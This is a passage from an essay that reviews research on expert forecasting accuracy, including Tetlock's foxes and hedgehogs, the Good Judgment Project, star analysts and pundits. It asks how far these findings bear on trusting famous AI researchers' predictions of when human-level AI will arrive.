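The names come from the Greek poet Archilochus's line that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing, which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin made famous. Tetlock built his scale from a questionnaire about how the experts reason. For example, he asked which of Berlin's animals they thought they resembled, and whether they could usually see how both sides of a conflict might be right. He then used factor analysis, a method for finding answers that tend to go together, to place each person on a single line from hedgehog to fox. A Marxist and a libertarian could both be hedgehogs. Left-wing and right-wing experts did about equally well, according to the Long Now Foundation's (2007) summary of a talk by Tetlock.

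According to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, Tetlock found the distinction by searching through many possible explanations, not by setting out to show that foxes do better, so the result calls for some caution. The post names about nine candidates, from education to ideology. If nine independent candidates all had no real effect, there would still be about a 9% chance that at least one would pass a 1% significance test. The result is more believable because the foxes' advantage held on short-range and long-range questions, and among experts and dilettantes alike. It still needed a test on new forecasters, which later tournaments provided.

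Foxes scored 0.04 above hedgehogs on the composite measure. That is four times the gap between the average expert and the chimp, but less than the 0.055 by which the best statistical models beat the foxes. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* also reports that the best foxes explained 20% of the variation in outcomes and the worst hedgehogs less than 7%, but comparing the extremes makes the difference between the groups look larger than it was.

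Foxes forecast better inside their own field than outside it, but hedgehogs forecast worse inside theirs, and worst when they made long-range forecasts about their own specialty. On average the two patterns roughly cancel out, which may be why expertise seemed to make so little difference overall. More knowledge can give hedgehogs more arguments for their one big idea. LeCompte's explanation for their results is that they become less flexible as they learn more, and that their errors grow the further ahead they project a rigid view.

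This result is a reason to doubt a famous AI researcher's forecast of when human-level AI will arrive, since that is usually a long-range forecast in the researcher's own field. But it applies only if the researcher is a hedgehog. A fox with the same knowledge should be a better source than an outsider.

Tetlock also measured how much the experts changed their minds once they learned the outcome. Beforehand, he asked them how likely the outcome was if their own view of the situation was correct, and how likely it was if a rival view was correct. He then used Bayes' theorem to calculate from their answers how much they should change their minds. Foxes made 59% of the calculated change after a failed forecast and 60% after a successful one, while hedgehogs made 19% after a failed forecast and 80% after a successful one.

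The asymmetry in how hedgehogs update their beliefs matters more than their stubbornness. Suppose a forecaster is alternately right and wrong, and should gain ten points of confidence after each success and lose ten after each failure. A fox gains about six points after a success and loses about six after a failure, while a hedgehog gains eight and loses only two. The hedgehog therefore grows steadily more confident on a record no better than a coin toss.

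The largest errors came from people with extreme expectations of good or bad news, whom Tetlock calls boomsters and doomsters. In the op-ed he reports that boomsters' ten-year forecasts gave rosy scenarios an average probability of 65%, and 15% of those scenarios came true. Doomsters gave bleak scenarios an average probability of 70%, and 12% came true. If every forecast had matched its group's average, boomsters would have had a Brier score of about 0.38 and doomsters about 0.44. Giving every scenario a one-in-three chance would have lowered those scores to about 0.16 and 0.15.

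Hedgehogs forecast much better as a group than individually. Collins reports that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes'. The hedgehogs' average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat only about 70% of individual foxes. Hedgehogs make big errors in different directions, so averaging cancels out much of the error. Tschoegl, who spent six years in Tokyo forecasting the Japanese economy for a bank's fund-manager clients, thinks those clients made use of this. Tschoegl and Armstrong describe the clients' habits as roughly equivalent to averaging the forecasts of four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog. Averaging doesn't cancel the errors when every hedgehog leans the same way, which is a danger if the famous people a government hears from all run AI companies.

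Foxes tend to assign too much probability to detailed scenarios. Around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, Tetlock asked experts how likely Canada was to break up, first as a simple question and then through detailed scenarios involving elections, referendum results and recessions. The probabilities for the simple question added up to 1, as they should, but those for the scenarios added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among foxes, who found every story a little plausible. When the foxes then adjusted their numbers to add up to 1, they were no more accurate than hedgehogs.

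### The hedgehogs' objections

The economist John Cochrane's *In Defense of the Hedgehogs* (Cato Unbound, 2011) argued that much of the economy is inherently unforecastable, so failing to predict a crash doesn't make an economist incompetent. Cochrane also thought that Tetlock had asked the wrong questions, because hedgehogs are very good at conditional forecasts, such as how growth would change if the government passed a big stimulus, and Tetlock had only asked what growth would be.

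In a study like Tetlock's, two experts can get the same score even if one understands the economy better. Suppose a hedgehog correctly believes that a stimulus would raise the chance of strong growth from 20% to 80%, while a fox believes it would raise it only from 40% to 60%. If both give the stimulus a 50% chance of passing, both will put the chance of strong growth at 50% and get the same score.

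But Cochrane's argument explains only why hedgehogs would do no better than foxes, and they did worse. For the argument to explain that, hedgehogs would also have to be unusually bad at predicting which policies governments adopt. In their reply, *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011), Gardner and Tetlock say there is virtually no evidence that experts are better or worse at predicting policy changes than at predicting the results of those changes. They add that people tend to become less accurate as they judge more complicated combinations of events.

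They agree that the idea should be tested but warn that this would be hard. Governments seldom enact exactly the policy a forecaster had in mind, so the forecaster can say that the condition was never met. The economist Robin Hanson is more optimistic in Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs*. He suggests collecting many conditional forecasts and scoring only those whose conditions came true. That would take a larger study than Tetlock's already enormous one, and Hanson complains that Cochrane showed no interest in joining it. The objection is still serious for AI, where a researcher may know a lot about what ten times more computing power would do but very little about whether anyone will pay for it.

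Gardner and Tetlock think the hedgehogs have a better defence, which is that they predict more than their share of real surprises. They also raise many false alarms. Whether the correct predictions justify the false alarms is a value judgment, and a minister responsible for preventing disasters might reasonably decide that they do. As a claim about accuracy, however, the defence fails. LeCompte reports that Tetlock tried giving extra credit for bold forecasts that came true, adjusting for question difficulty, and giving partial credit for near misses. Only implausibly large adjustments closed the gap. Some hedgehogs also said that they would be proved right in the long run, but they disagreed about where the world was heading, so only a few of them could be.

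In Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock*, the economist Bryan Caplan objects that Tetlock avoided questions that experts would find dumb. This left out everything on which a field has reached a solid consensus, so the experts had little chance to show what they knew. Random guessing was also more accurate than it would otherwise have been, because the questions had already narrowed the future down to three sensible ranges. These are fair reasons to doubt that experts in general are barely better than chance. They are a much weaker defence of hedgehogs, or famous experts, because their colleagues faced the same kind of questions.

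### Anonymity and low stakes

Hanson notes that Tetlock had to promise the experts anonymity before they would take part. Gardner and Tetlock explain that a well-known pundit would otherwise have every reason to refuse, because a bad score would damage the pundit's reputation and even a good one would probably fall short of what fans expect. Some of the most famous experts may have declined even with the promise. If so, the sample covers a narrower range of fame than exists among political experts as a whole, which would tend to make any link between fame and accuracy look weaker than it is.

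Anonymity also has an advantage, because it removes most of the incentive to stand out. Sought-after experts were still more overconfident, which suggests that they believed what they said or that overconfidence had become a habit. They might be even more overconfident on air, where they have an audience to impress.

The effect of low stakes is less clear. Collins suggests that many of the answers were off the top of the head, because nobody builds a model for every survey question. People might do better with money or their reputation at risk. Some hedgehogs said they made forecasts to influence events or give reporters a soundbite, not to be accurate. LeCompte reports Tetlock's reply that this motive had no apparent relation to whether someone was a hedgehog or to how accurate they were.

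### How far AI researchers resemble pundits

Bueno de Mesquita (2010), a political scientist who forecasts with game theory, says Tetlock's results should have surprised nobody. Expertise is a large store of facts about a subject, and training in a subject doesn't usually include turning those facts into predictions. That seems equally true of machine learning. Someone who learns to build a neural network learns a great deal about neural networks but gets little practice at estimating the probability of events in 2035.

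AI researchers also differ from Tetlock's experts in how they became prominent, though. Commentary was part of the job for everyone in Tetlock's sample, and the famous experts were those whose commentary was most in demand. Many well-known AI researchers became prominent for technical work before they received media attention. If television selects for overconfidence, that selection contributed less to Hinton's prominence than to that of a regular guest on a political talk show. An AI company's chief executive is more like a pundit, but can also direct the company to bring about what he or she predicts.

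AI also changes faster than most of what Tetlock studied. His experts lost points mainly by predicting change that didn't come, in a period when the status quo usually held. Someone who predicted the status quo in AI over the past few years would have done badly. Tetlock's finding against hedgehogs could still apply, because the simple rules that beat the experts by the widest margins extended recent trends, and in AI the recent trend is rapid improvement. The forecasters comparable to his hedgehogs would then be those who expect a sharp break from that trend, whether a sudden leap to superintelligence or a halt in progress next year.

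## Thinking style and accuracy in later forecasting tournaments

In 2011, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started a four-year forecasting tournament that allowed Tetlock's distinction between foxes and hedgehogs to be tested on new people. Thinking style predicted accuracy only modestly, and earlier accuracy predicted it much better. This is awkward for the minister, who can listen to how a famous researcher thinks but will rarely find the researcher's forecasting scores.

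### The Good Judgment Project

Five academic teams competed. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016) report in *Superforecasting* that more than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. IARPA chose about 500 questions, most of which stayed open for a few months. One was whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January 2012.

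The project's forecasters were volunteers who received a flat fee, so they had much less to gain from attracting attention than a pundit does. The researchers randomly gave about half of them an hour of training in comparing an event with similar past ones, averaging estimates from different sources, and avoiding common biases. The training improved accuracy by 8 to 10% a year, according to *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020). The researchers also assigned some volunteers to teams of about 15, who argued over the evidence online. Teams were 23% more accurate than people working alone, according to a figure quoted in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019).

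Kokotajlo also quotes a claim that the project beat a prediction market of professional intelligence analysts by 25 to 30%, even though the analysts had classified information. This is some evidence against relying on inside knowledge, but the project combined many people's forecasts with its own algorithms, so the result doesn't show that a typical volunteer could beat a typical analyst.

At the end of each season, the researchers named the most accurate 2% of forecasters "superforecasters" and put them in elite teams for the following year. There were 60 superforecasters in the second year and about 180 by the fourth. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed highly accurate two years running, although one would expect people who came top partly by luck to fall back the next year. About 70% of them kept their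 status from one year to the next, according to Kokotajlo, and the year-to-year correlation in accuracy across all forecasters was 0.65.

Those two numbers are consistent only if the elite teams helped. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.65 would keep only about 27% of the top 2% in place the next year. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* reports that members of the elite teams were more likely than others to share news and ask their teammates questions, which probably explains part of why more than 27% stayed. So the superforecasters' record overstates how well a person's past accuracy predicts their future accuracy when nothing else changes.

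Ordinary volunteers provide a cleaner test of whether forecasting is a skill. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after only 25 questions had closed, when the average person had answered about 15. The two groups' accuracy stayed more than half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the two years. Atanasov and colleagues randomly split each person's questions in half for 515 people who had worked alone. Accuracy on one half correlated at 0.75 with accuracy on the other, so forecasting these events was a skill.

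### Intelligence, knowledge and effort

Mellers and colleagues analysed 743 people who forecast in both of the first two years. Their average Brier score was 0.30, against 0.53 for someone who gives every outcome the same probability. (This version of the score adds up the errors on all the outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1.)

Before each season the volunteers took tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. The tests included pattern puzzles and questions with a tempting wrong answer. The combined test scores and knowledge of current affairs each had a correlation of 0.22 with forecasting accuracy. For the pattern puzzles, the correlation fell from 0.22 on the first 50 forecasting questions to 0.10 on the last 50, which suggests that practice can partly make up for lower ability.

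Intelligence would probably matter more in a less select group. These volunteers scored almost as well as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on one of the tests. Well-known AI researchers are at least as select, so the minister can't expect to learn much about the accuracy of their forecasts by working out which of them is most intelligent.

Working habits predicted accuracy better than traits did. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.30 with the time people spent on a question before forecasting and 0.49 with the number of forecasts they made per question. The second correlation is weaker evidence of skill than its size suggests, because people who revise often can use the latest news, and events get easier to predict as the deadline approaches. When Mellers and colleagues looked only at each person's first forecast, the advantage of frequent updaters disappeared.

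Intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness together explained about 10% of the variation in accuracy. Adding training, teamwork and working habits raised this to about 41%.

### Open-mindedness and the fox-hedgehog question

Actively open-minded thinking is the tendency to weigh new evidence against a favoured belief, to spend enough time on a problem before giving up, and to carefully consider other people's opinions. Researchers measure it by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness", which an open-minded person should reject.

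Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013), in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, tested why open-minded thinking might improve accuracy. In one experiment, 183 people saw a few dozen objects on a screen for four seconds and had to say which kind was the most common. They could look as many times as they liked. Open-minded people looked more often and were more accurate. When the researchers fixed the number of looks in a second experiment, the advantage in accuracy disappeared.

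In a third experiment, 200 people predicted the results of ten past American football games and could ask for facts about the teams first. Open-minded people asked for more facts. They did better on the six games that the stronger team won but, if anything, slightly worse on the four upsets, where the facts favored the losing team. So open-mindedness seems to help by making people collect more information, which is useful only if that information predicts the outcome. An open-minded person who gathered expert opinion on AI a few years ago would have found that most experts expected slower progress than occurred.

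Mellers and colleagues report a small correlation, 0.10, between open-mindedness and accuracy in the tournament. Atanasov and colleagues found no clear effect of open-mindedness after controlling for intelligence, political knowledge, training and updating habits.

Tetlock's own distinction between hedgehogs and foxes, as measured here, predicted accuracy no better. Mellers and colleagues explained Berlin's two types to the volunteers and asked them to rate themselves on a five-point scale. More fox-like people were more accurate, but the correlation was only 0.09, which the researchers didn't count as significant. A correlation of that size would explain less than 1% of the variation in accuracy.

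This is a weak test of Tetlock's original result, though. A single self-rating is much cruder than his questionnaire, and there is some doubt about what the researchers scored, since they list values from 1.9 to 6, which one five-point question can't produce. But noise alone probably doesn't explain the low correlation. If half the variation in people's answers was noise, the true correlation would still be only about 0.13. A stronger reason to discount the test is that the tournament had few long-range questions and most of its forecasters weren't specialists in the subjects they were forecasting, so it hardly tested specialists' long-range forecasts, where Tetlock's hedgehogs did worst.

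Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, reanalysed the project's data on 9,694 forecasters and 29 variables, including the fox-hedgehog question. They objected that the usual scoring rewards people for waiting, because it ignores the days before a person's first forecast. Their preferred rule scores those days as if the person had given every outcome equal odds, and gives errors more weight as the deadline approaches. Under every rule they tried, personality and thinking style had very small effects or none, and the result for the fox-hedgehog question varied with the rule. The benefits of training and teamwork disappeared under the rules that accounted for timing.

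The tiny effects that Schuler and colleagues found conflict less with the earlier results than they appear to. Schuler and colleagues compared traits with scores on individual questions, which are mostly luck, while Mellers and colleagues compared them with each person's average over many questions. Based on how consistent scores were in the Mellers study, a correlation of 0.22 with a person's average would shrink to about 0.05 on a single question. The largest effects of thinking style in Schuler and colleagues' reanalysis are about that size.

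### Small, frequent changes of mind

Atanasov and colleagues found that forecasters who changed their minds often were more accurate if the changes were small. The average volunteer made two forecasts per question and changed them by 20 percentage points at a time. Superforecasters made about five and changed them by 11 points. Among people who worked alone, those who made small, frequent updates had an average Brier score of 0.292, on a scale from 0 (best) to 2, and those who made large, infrequent updates had an average of 0.432.

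Small updates were mainly a sign that the first forecast had been good and needed less correction. People who updated frequently tended to improve later. Deliberately making smaller updates wouldn't help much. When the researchers simulated shrinking everyone's updates by 30%, the final forecasts got up to 4% worse, and most people would have done slightly better with larger updates.

The researchers warn that the pattern may not hold where a lot of information arrives at once, as it does in drug trials. AI may be such a field, because the test results for a new model can settle several arguments at the same time. A researcher who suddenly moves a prediction by ten years might be overreacting or might have seen important evidence.

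### Scoring style from written explanations

The tournament forecasters also wrote short explanations of their forecasts. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, used software to score these for thinking style. One measure was whether the writer compared the event with similar past cases. When asked whether North Korea would launch a missile, one forecaster speculated about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored, while another used a base rate, or how often such things happen, by noting that the last comparable launch had been in 2017. Another measure, dialectical complexity, is how far a writer grapples with conflicting views, judged roughly by whether they write "however" instead of "moreover".

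The researchers applied the software to about 69,000 explanations from the Good Judgment Project and 27,500 from a 2019 tournament. In the older data, accuracy had a correlation of 0.32 with comparison to past cases and 0.28 with dialectical complexity. But those figures combine superforecasters in elite teams with untrained people working alone, and such groups differ in both accuracy and writing style. In the 2019 tournament, where nobody worked in teams, the correlations were 0.18 and 0.20. Word count had a correlation of 0.12 with accuracy.

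This supports Tetlock's account of good judgment better than the self-ratings do. People seem to be poor judges of their own reasoning. In the project's fourth year, forecasters ticked a box when they thought they had made a comparison with past cases. These self-reports had a correlation of only 0.15 with accuracy, compared with 0.33 for the software's classification of what they had written. So the minister would probably learn more from reading a researcher's arguments than from asking whether the researcher is open-minded.

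The correlations are easier to compare if one imagines choosing between two forecasters using only one measure. The last column assumes that both the measure and accuracy follow bell curves.

| What the chooser knows | Correlation with accuracy | Chance of picking the more accurate forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Who calls themselves more of a fox (Mellers and colleagues) | 0.09 | 53% |
| Who scores higher on open-mindedness (Mellers and colleagues) | 0.10 | 53% |
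| Who compares more with past cases, 2019 data (Karvetski and colleagues) | 0.18 | 56% |
| Who scores higher on intelligence tests (Mellers and colleagues) | 0.22 | 57% |
| Who makes smaller updates (Atanasov and colleagues) | 0.45 | 65% |
| Who was more accurate on other questions (Atanasov and colleagues) | 0.75 | 77% |

The last row relies on more than fifty questions per person, far more than most public figures have ever answered. But by a rough calculation from the same data, a record of ten questions would still correlate at about 0.5 with later accuracy, which is better than any other predictor in the table, provided the later questions are of the same kind.

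### Reading style from interviews

Karvetski and colleagues scored explanations written by people who were trying to be accurate and had little audience to impress. Even so, style only weakly indicated who had written a given explanation. Given one explanation from a superforecaster and one from an ordinary trained team member, their model would identify the superforecaster's about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That figure would probably be lower on new explanations, because it comes from the same ones they used to build the model.

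An interview is a worse source because the guest gets a few seconds for each answer, and producers may keep only the most striking one. Some of Tetlock's hedgehogs said they made forecasts to give reporters a soundbite, and a fox on television might do the same. Suppose someone's interview style has a correlation of 0.5 with their tournament style. If tournament style has a correlation of 0.18 with accuracy, interview style would have a correlation of only about 0.09 with accuracy, no better than asking people whether they are foxes.

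People can also adopt a careful style when they know they will be judged on it. In the fourth year, the project told some forecasters that it would judge them on how well their explanations followed the training guidelines. Karvetski and colleagues estimate that this added about 21 words to an explanation and increased comparisons with past cases by about as much as being a superforecaster did. But it improved accuracy by only 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 for being a superforecaster. If ministers rewarded advisers for talking like foxes, the advisers would probably talk that way more often but forecast only slightly better.

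Hedging is an especially poor clue to a forecaster's accuracy. Words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" were associated with greater accuracy in the 2019 tournament but not in the Good Judgment Project, where training made people more accurate and their language less tentative. A trained forecaster may have less need for "perhaps" after writing "30%". Amodei's cautious-sounding statement that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" doesn't indicate what probability he had in mind.

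Changes of mind are harder to fake because public predictions have dates. Hassabis's three predictions about AGI in 2026 show that he updates fairly often, which is mildly encouraging. Each one moved the date closer, which could mean the news kept surprising him or he moved the date too little the first time. Without probabilities, nobody can tell whether his updates were small in the sense Atanasov and colleagues measured.

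## Fame and accuracy among economists, analysts and academics

Economists and stock analysts publish numerical, dated forecasts under their own names, which AI researchers seldom do. If fame goes with inaccuracy, as Tetlock weakly found for political experts, the link should be easier to see in these fields, but it is mostly absent. Professional standing, such as citations or a place on a list of star analysts, barely predicts accuracy in either direction. Two results clearly link prominence with lower accuracy, but in both cases other data point the other way.

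### Academics predicting experiments

The cleanest test is *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), by the economists DellaVigna and Pope. They recruited nearly 10,000 people online to press two keys alternately for ten minutes, under 18 schemes for motivating them. Some earned a cent for every 100 points, some earned money for the Red Cross, and some were only asked to try hard. Before looking at the full results, DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academics to forecast the average score in 15 of the schemes, and gave them the results of the other three as a guide.

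DellaVigna and Pope kept the academics anonymous in the data, so a bold forecast brought no publicity. They also paid five randomly chosen forecasters based on the size of their own errors. A prize for the best forecaster would have encouraged the risky forecasts that can win contests.

The average academic missed by 169 points, on scores that averaged about 1,940. Full professors missed by about 16 points more than assistant professors did, but after allowing for citations and field, the gap shrinks to 11 points and could easily be chance. With rank and field held fixed, the most-cited tenth of the academics missed by an estimated 10 points more than the least-cited tenth. A rough calculation from the paper's standard errors puts the most-cited tenth anywhere from 52 points worse to 31 points better than the least-cited tenth. The study therefore rules out a large benefit from being well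 cited, though a modest one is still possible.

Eminent professors took as long over the survey as everyone else, so there is no sign that they rushed it. Having published on the subject of a particular scheme didn't improve accuracy either.

DellaVigna and Pope asked the academics how many of the 15 forecasts various groups would get within 100 points of the actual result. The academics expected the 15 most-cited participants to do better than the rest, but they did worse. Economists therefore make the same mistake about their colleagues as a minister who trusts the most eminent researcher.

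Accuracy on a single earlier question was a slightly better guide. That question concerned a scheme that paid four cents per 100 points. The academics already knew the results for one cent and ten cents, so they could work out a good answer. Those who came 100 points closer on that question were about 10 points closer on each of the others. This is equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.2, which is reasonable for a measure based on one answer.

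But when DellaVigna and Pope used that answer, along with measures such as effort and confidence, to predict which fifth of the academics would be most accurate, that fifth did no better than the whole group. The same method worked well on students, where the fifth it picked had errors 15% smaller than the academics'. The likely reason is that the academics differed less in skill. If leading AI researchers are similarly close in skill, a short track record won't be a good way to tell which of them forecast better.

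Asking more people worked much better than looking for the right person. The average forecast of five randomly chosen academics missed by 114 points, a third less than a single academic's forecast.

### Established economists

In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont (2002) found that economists made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became older and more established. Lamont used data from the annual *Business Week* survey, as Marinovic and colleagues later did, so the two studies are not independent evidence that economists try to stand out.

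Lamont's sample covered 118 economists between 1971 and 1992, according to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996). Their forecasts of growth in national output moved 0.22 percentage points further from the consensus with every ten years of experience. That is a large shift, since growth is often only 2 or 3%. Suppose the consensus typically misses by one point, and a new forecaster typically strays from it by half a point in a random direction. The new forecaster's typical error is then about 1.12 points, and it would rise to about 1.37 after twenty years at Lamont's rate.

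Most economists didn't drift like this, so the average is misleading. Those who stayed with one employer changed little over their careers. The big increase came among 11 people who founded consulting firms under their own names. Lamont attributes this to owners wanting publicity more than employees do, which fits the earlier finding by Laster and colleagues that independent forecasters strayed furthest from the consensus. But the sample is tiny, and some of the 11 may have founded firms because they had already grown surer of their own views.

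So Lamont measured experience, not fame, and the effect seems to depend on whether the forecaster's name is also the product.

Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic forecasts and microeconomic forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, repeated the test on a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and got results that contradict Lamont's. Stark argues that a difference in the two surveys' methods can explain both sets of results. One difference is that *Business Week* printed names, while the Philadelphia survey doesn't reveal who made which forecast. If that is the reason, established economists can forecast as well as their juniors but choose not to when their names are published. But this explanation fits poorly with the finding by Marinovic and colleagues that anonymous forecasts were more spread out than named ones.

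### Star analysts

Banks and brokers employ analysts to forecast companies' earnings and to recommend which shares to buy or sell. *Institutional Investor* magazine and *The Wall Street Journal* have both published annual rankings of star analysts, and a place on either list can help an analyst's career considerably. The *Journal* said it ranked analysts on performance alone, while the magazine gave little information about its criteria, according to a summary of research by HKUST (2013), a Hong Kong university.

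In *Are the Wall Street Analyst Rankings Popularity Contests?*, Emery and Li (2009) studied 5,941 analysts between 1993 and 2005, comparing the stars named by *Institutional Investor* magazine and the *Wall Street Journal* with other analysts. Performance had some influence on who made the lists, but already being well known mattered more, even for the *Journal*'s list. In the year after analysts became stars, their earnings forecasts were not significantly different from other analysts', whichever list they were on. The share recommendations of the magazine's stars were also not significantly different from other analysts', but the *Journal*'s stars made significantly worse recommendations.

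*Anatomy of the Financial Analyst Rankings*, a similar analysis covering 1994 to 2001, reports slightly more favorable results for the magazine's stars. Their earnings forecasts were significantly more accurate than those of other analysts, but only by a modest amount.

A list based partly on performance can fail to find better forecasters because one year's performance contains a lot of luck. Suppose the correlation between analysts' results in one year and the next is only 0.1. The top 5% in the first year would average about two standard deviations above the mean that year, but only 0.2 standard deviations above it the next. In the second year, they would beat a randomly chosen colleague about 56% of the time, an advantage that is easy to miss in noisy data.

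Kucheev, Ruiz and Sorensson (2015), in *Star sell-side analysts listed by Institutional Investor, The Wall Street Journal*, compared four star lists between 2003 and 2013. They calculated the return from buying the shares that each list's analysts favoured and betting against those they disliked. The *Journal*'s stars came first, averaging 1.58% a month above the expected return, or about 21% a year compounded. This does not necessarily contradict Emery and Li's finding, because the two studies overlap for only three years and this ranking compares stars with other stars, not with analysts who are on no list.

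I would put more weight on the earnings forecasts in any case, because famous analysts can move share prices. *Investor Reaction to Celebrity Analysts* (Bonner, Hugon and Walther, 2007) measured celebrity by how much media coverage an analyst received. Investors reacted more strongly when a much-covered analyst changed an earnings forecast, even after controlling for the analyst's accuracy. Price movements around the later earnings announcements suggested that the first reaction had been too strong. A star's recommendation can therefore make money for a while simply because other people follow it, whereas an analyst has much less influence over what a company earns.

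Klement's investment newsletter *Star analysts think they know better* describes a study with a similar result. Star analysts became less accurate when they relied less on guidance, which is companies' forecasts of their own results. Yet share prices reacted 21% more strongly when a star departed from guidance than when an ordinary analyst did. The study's explanation is that stars sacrifice some accuracy to bring out new information. Klement disagrees, and thinks that stars depart from guidance to get noticed and that prices move because the stars are famous. The overreaction that Bonner and colleagues found gives Klement's view some support, since prices shouldn't overshoot if investors are responding only to good information.

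This evidence shows that investors give famous analysts more weight than their forecasts deserve, but not that media coverage makes analysts less accurate. In *Celebrity Analyst Influence on the Stock Market*, Karabin repeats the sensible advice to check an analyst's past performance first.

### Columnists and talk-show guests

In 2011, five students at Hamilton College in the United States scored predictions that people had volunteered in the media. For *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?*, Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues randomly picked 26 people from the most widely read columnists and the most frequent guests on three Sunday talk shows, then checked the predictions those people had made between September 2007 and December 2008. They checked 472 predictions, about 18 per person, according to the summary that a blogger, hmelman (2012), reprinted under the same title.

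Six people did significantly better than a coin flip, four did significantly worse, and the other 16 did not differ significantly from one. Hamilton College's *Welcome to beat the press* lists nine as better than a coin flip, which seems to count everyone in the students' top category, whether or not their results were significant.

Two of the four bad results arose because the students' significance test counted every hedge as a miss. The columnist George Will got 18 predictions right and 14 wrong, and hedged on 16, so he was right 56% of the time when he didn't hedge. The other affected result was the broadcaster Sam Donaldson's. Without the hedges, only Senator Lindsey Graham (13 right, 27 wrong) and the columnist Cal Thomas (1 right, 14 wrong) did significantly worse than a coin flip.

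The students concluded that pundits are no better than a coin flip, but that doesn't follow from 16 inconclusive records. With 18 predictions, someone whose true accuracy is 70% would pass their test only about half the time. A coin flip is also a strange benchmark when the questions vary so much in difficulty. For example, one columnist got credit for predicting that a huge number of American troops would stay in Iraq for a long time.

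Liberals did better than conservatives, in a period that ended with a large Democratic victory. The difference remained when Donaldson and colleagues left out predictions about the November election, but 16 months is too short to show that liberals are better forecasters. Many of the politicians were also campaigning. Two days before the election, Graham, a close ally of John McCain, was still predicting that McCain would win, despite clear polling to the contrary.

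The study offers a little evidence on Cochrane's claim that hedgehogs are good at conditional forecasts. The students scored "if X, then Y" predictions only when X had happened, as Hanson recommended, and found them slightly less accurate than the others. This is hardly a fair test of the claim, because the forecasters were pundits rather than economists using a model.

The main problem with using this sample to study the link between fame and accuracy is that everyone in it was famous, so the students had no obscure columnists for comparison. Researchers could now use language models to read thousands of transcripts instead of a few hundred, which would solve the problem of short records. The study would still need predictions from people who don't appear on television.

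### Publicity and professional standing

| Study | Measure of prominence | Link with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lamont | Years of experience | Negative, mainly among founders of firms named after themselves |
| Stark | Years of experience | Contradicts Lamont |
| DellaVigna and Pope | Academic rank | Weakly negative |
| DellaVigna and Pope | Citations | None found |
| Emery and Li | Place on a star list | None for earnings forecasts; negative for the *Journal* stars' recommendations |
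| *Anatomy of the Financial Analyst Rankings* | Place on a star list | Slightly positive for the magazine's stars' earnings forecasts |
| Kucheev and colleagues | Which star list | *Journal* stars' recommendations the most profitable of four lists |

It may well be that depending on publicity makes people less accurate, while professional standing doesn't predict accuracy either way. This would agree with what Tetlock found about experts in the limelight. However, no study in the table measures media attention. Bonner and colleagues did measure it, but they tested how investors react to famous analysts, not whether famous analysts are more accurate.

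Incentives could also explain this pattern. Lamont's economists had their forecasts published under their names, while the academics answered in private and could earn money for accuracy. Perhaps the most-cited professors would have made more extreme forecasts on television, and the founders of consulting firms less extreme ones in an anonymous survey.

Feedback seems to explain less. Analysts learn every quarter how accurate their forecasts were, and economists who forecast growth learn every year. Academics rarely record forecasts of experiments. If regular feedback made reputation a better guide to accuracy, star analysts should be clearly better than their colleagues, but they are at best slightly better. Feedback may improve everyone's forecasts without giving famous forecasters an advantage.

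### The closest match to AI research

The academics DellaVigna and Pope surveyed are the closest match to AI researchers, because they earn their standing through papers and citations and were forecasting research results. Predicting how well a new training method will do on a benchmark is a similar task, and I wouldn't expect a famous researcher to be much better at it than a competent unknown one.

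The academics' task was much less like predicting when human-level AI will arrive. They spent about twenty minutes predicting results from an experiment, with three of its other results to guide them. The experiment had already finished, so later events could not make their forecasts wrong. The arrival of human-level AI depends on investment, regulation and discoveries that nobody has made yet, and forecasters have no results from similar cases to start from.

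Chief executives of AI companies are more like the founders in Lamont's sample, whose reputations helped to sell their firms, or like politicians predicting victory for their own side. But research in finance suggests that their forecasts of their own companies' next results deserve attention. If analysts lose accuracy when they depart from company guidance, then managers know something useful about those results, which they can also influence.

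Lamont's finding is also harder to apply to AI because it depends on the consensus being a good forecast. Economic growth usually stays near its average, so economists who stray far from the consensus are usually less accurate. Consensus dates for AI progress have mostly been too late, so forecasting earlier dates would have improved accuracy.

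## Collections of public predictions about when human-level AI will arrive

People have publicly predicted when human-level AI will arrive since the 1950s, and several groups have collected these predictions. In these collections, people who made public statements predicted dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys. This result bears more directly on prominence than any other in AI, but the samples were very small, and an early date isn't necessarily inaccurate. A better-known result from the same data, that experts' predictions look just like amateurs', came from misreading a spreadsheet column.

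### The MIRI dataset

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI. They found 257 made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI or a statement that could be converted into one. The rest had no date, such as arguments that AI is impossible.

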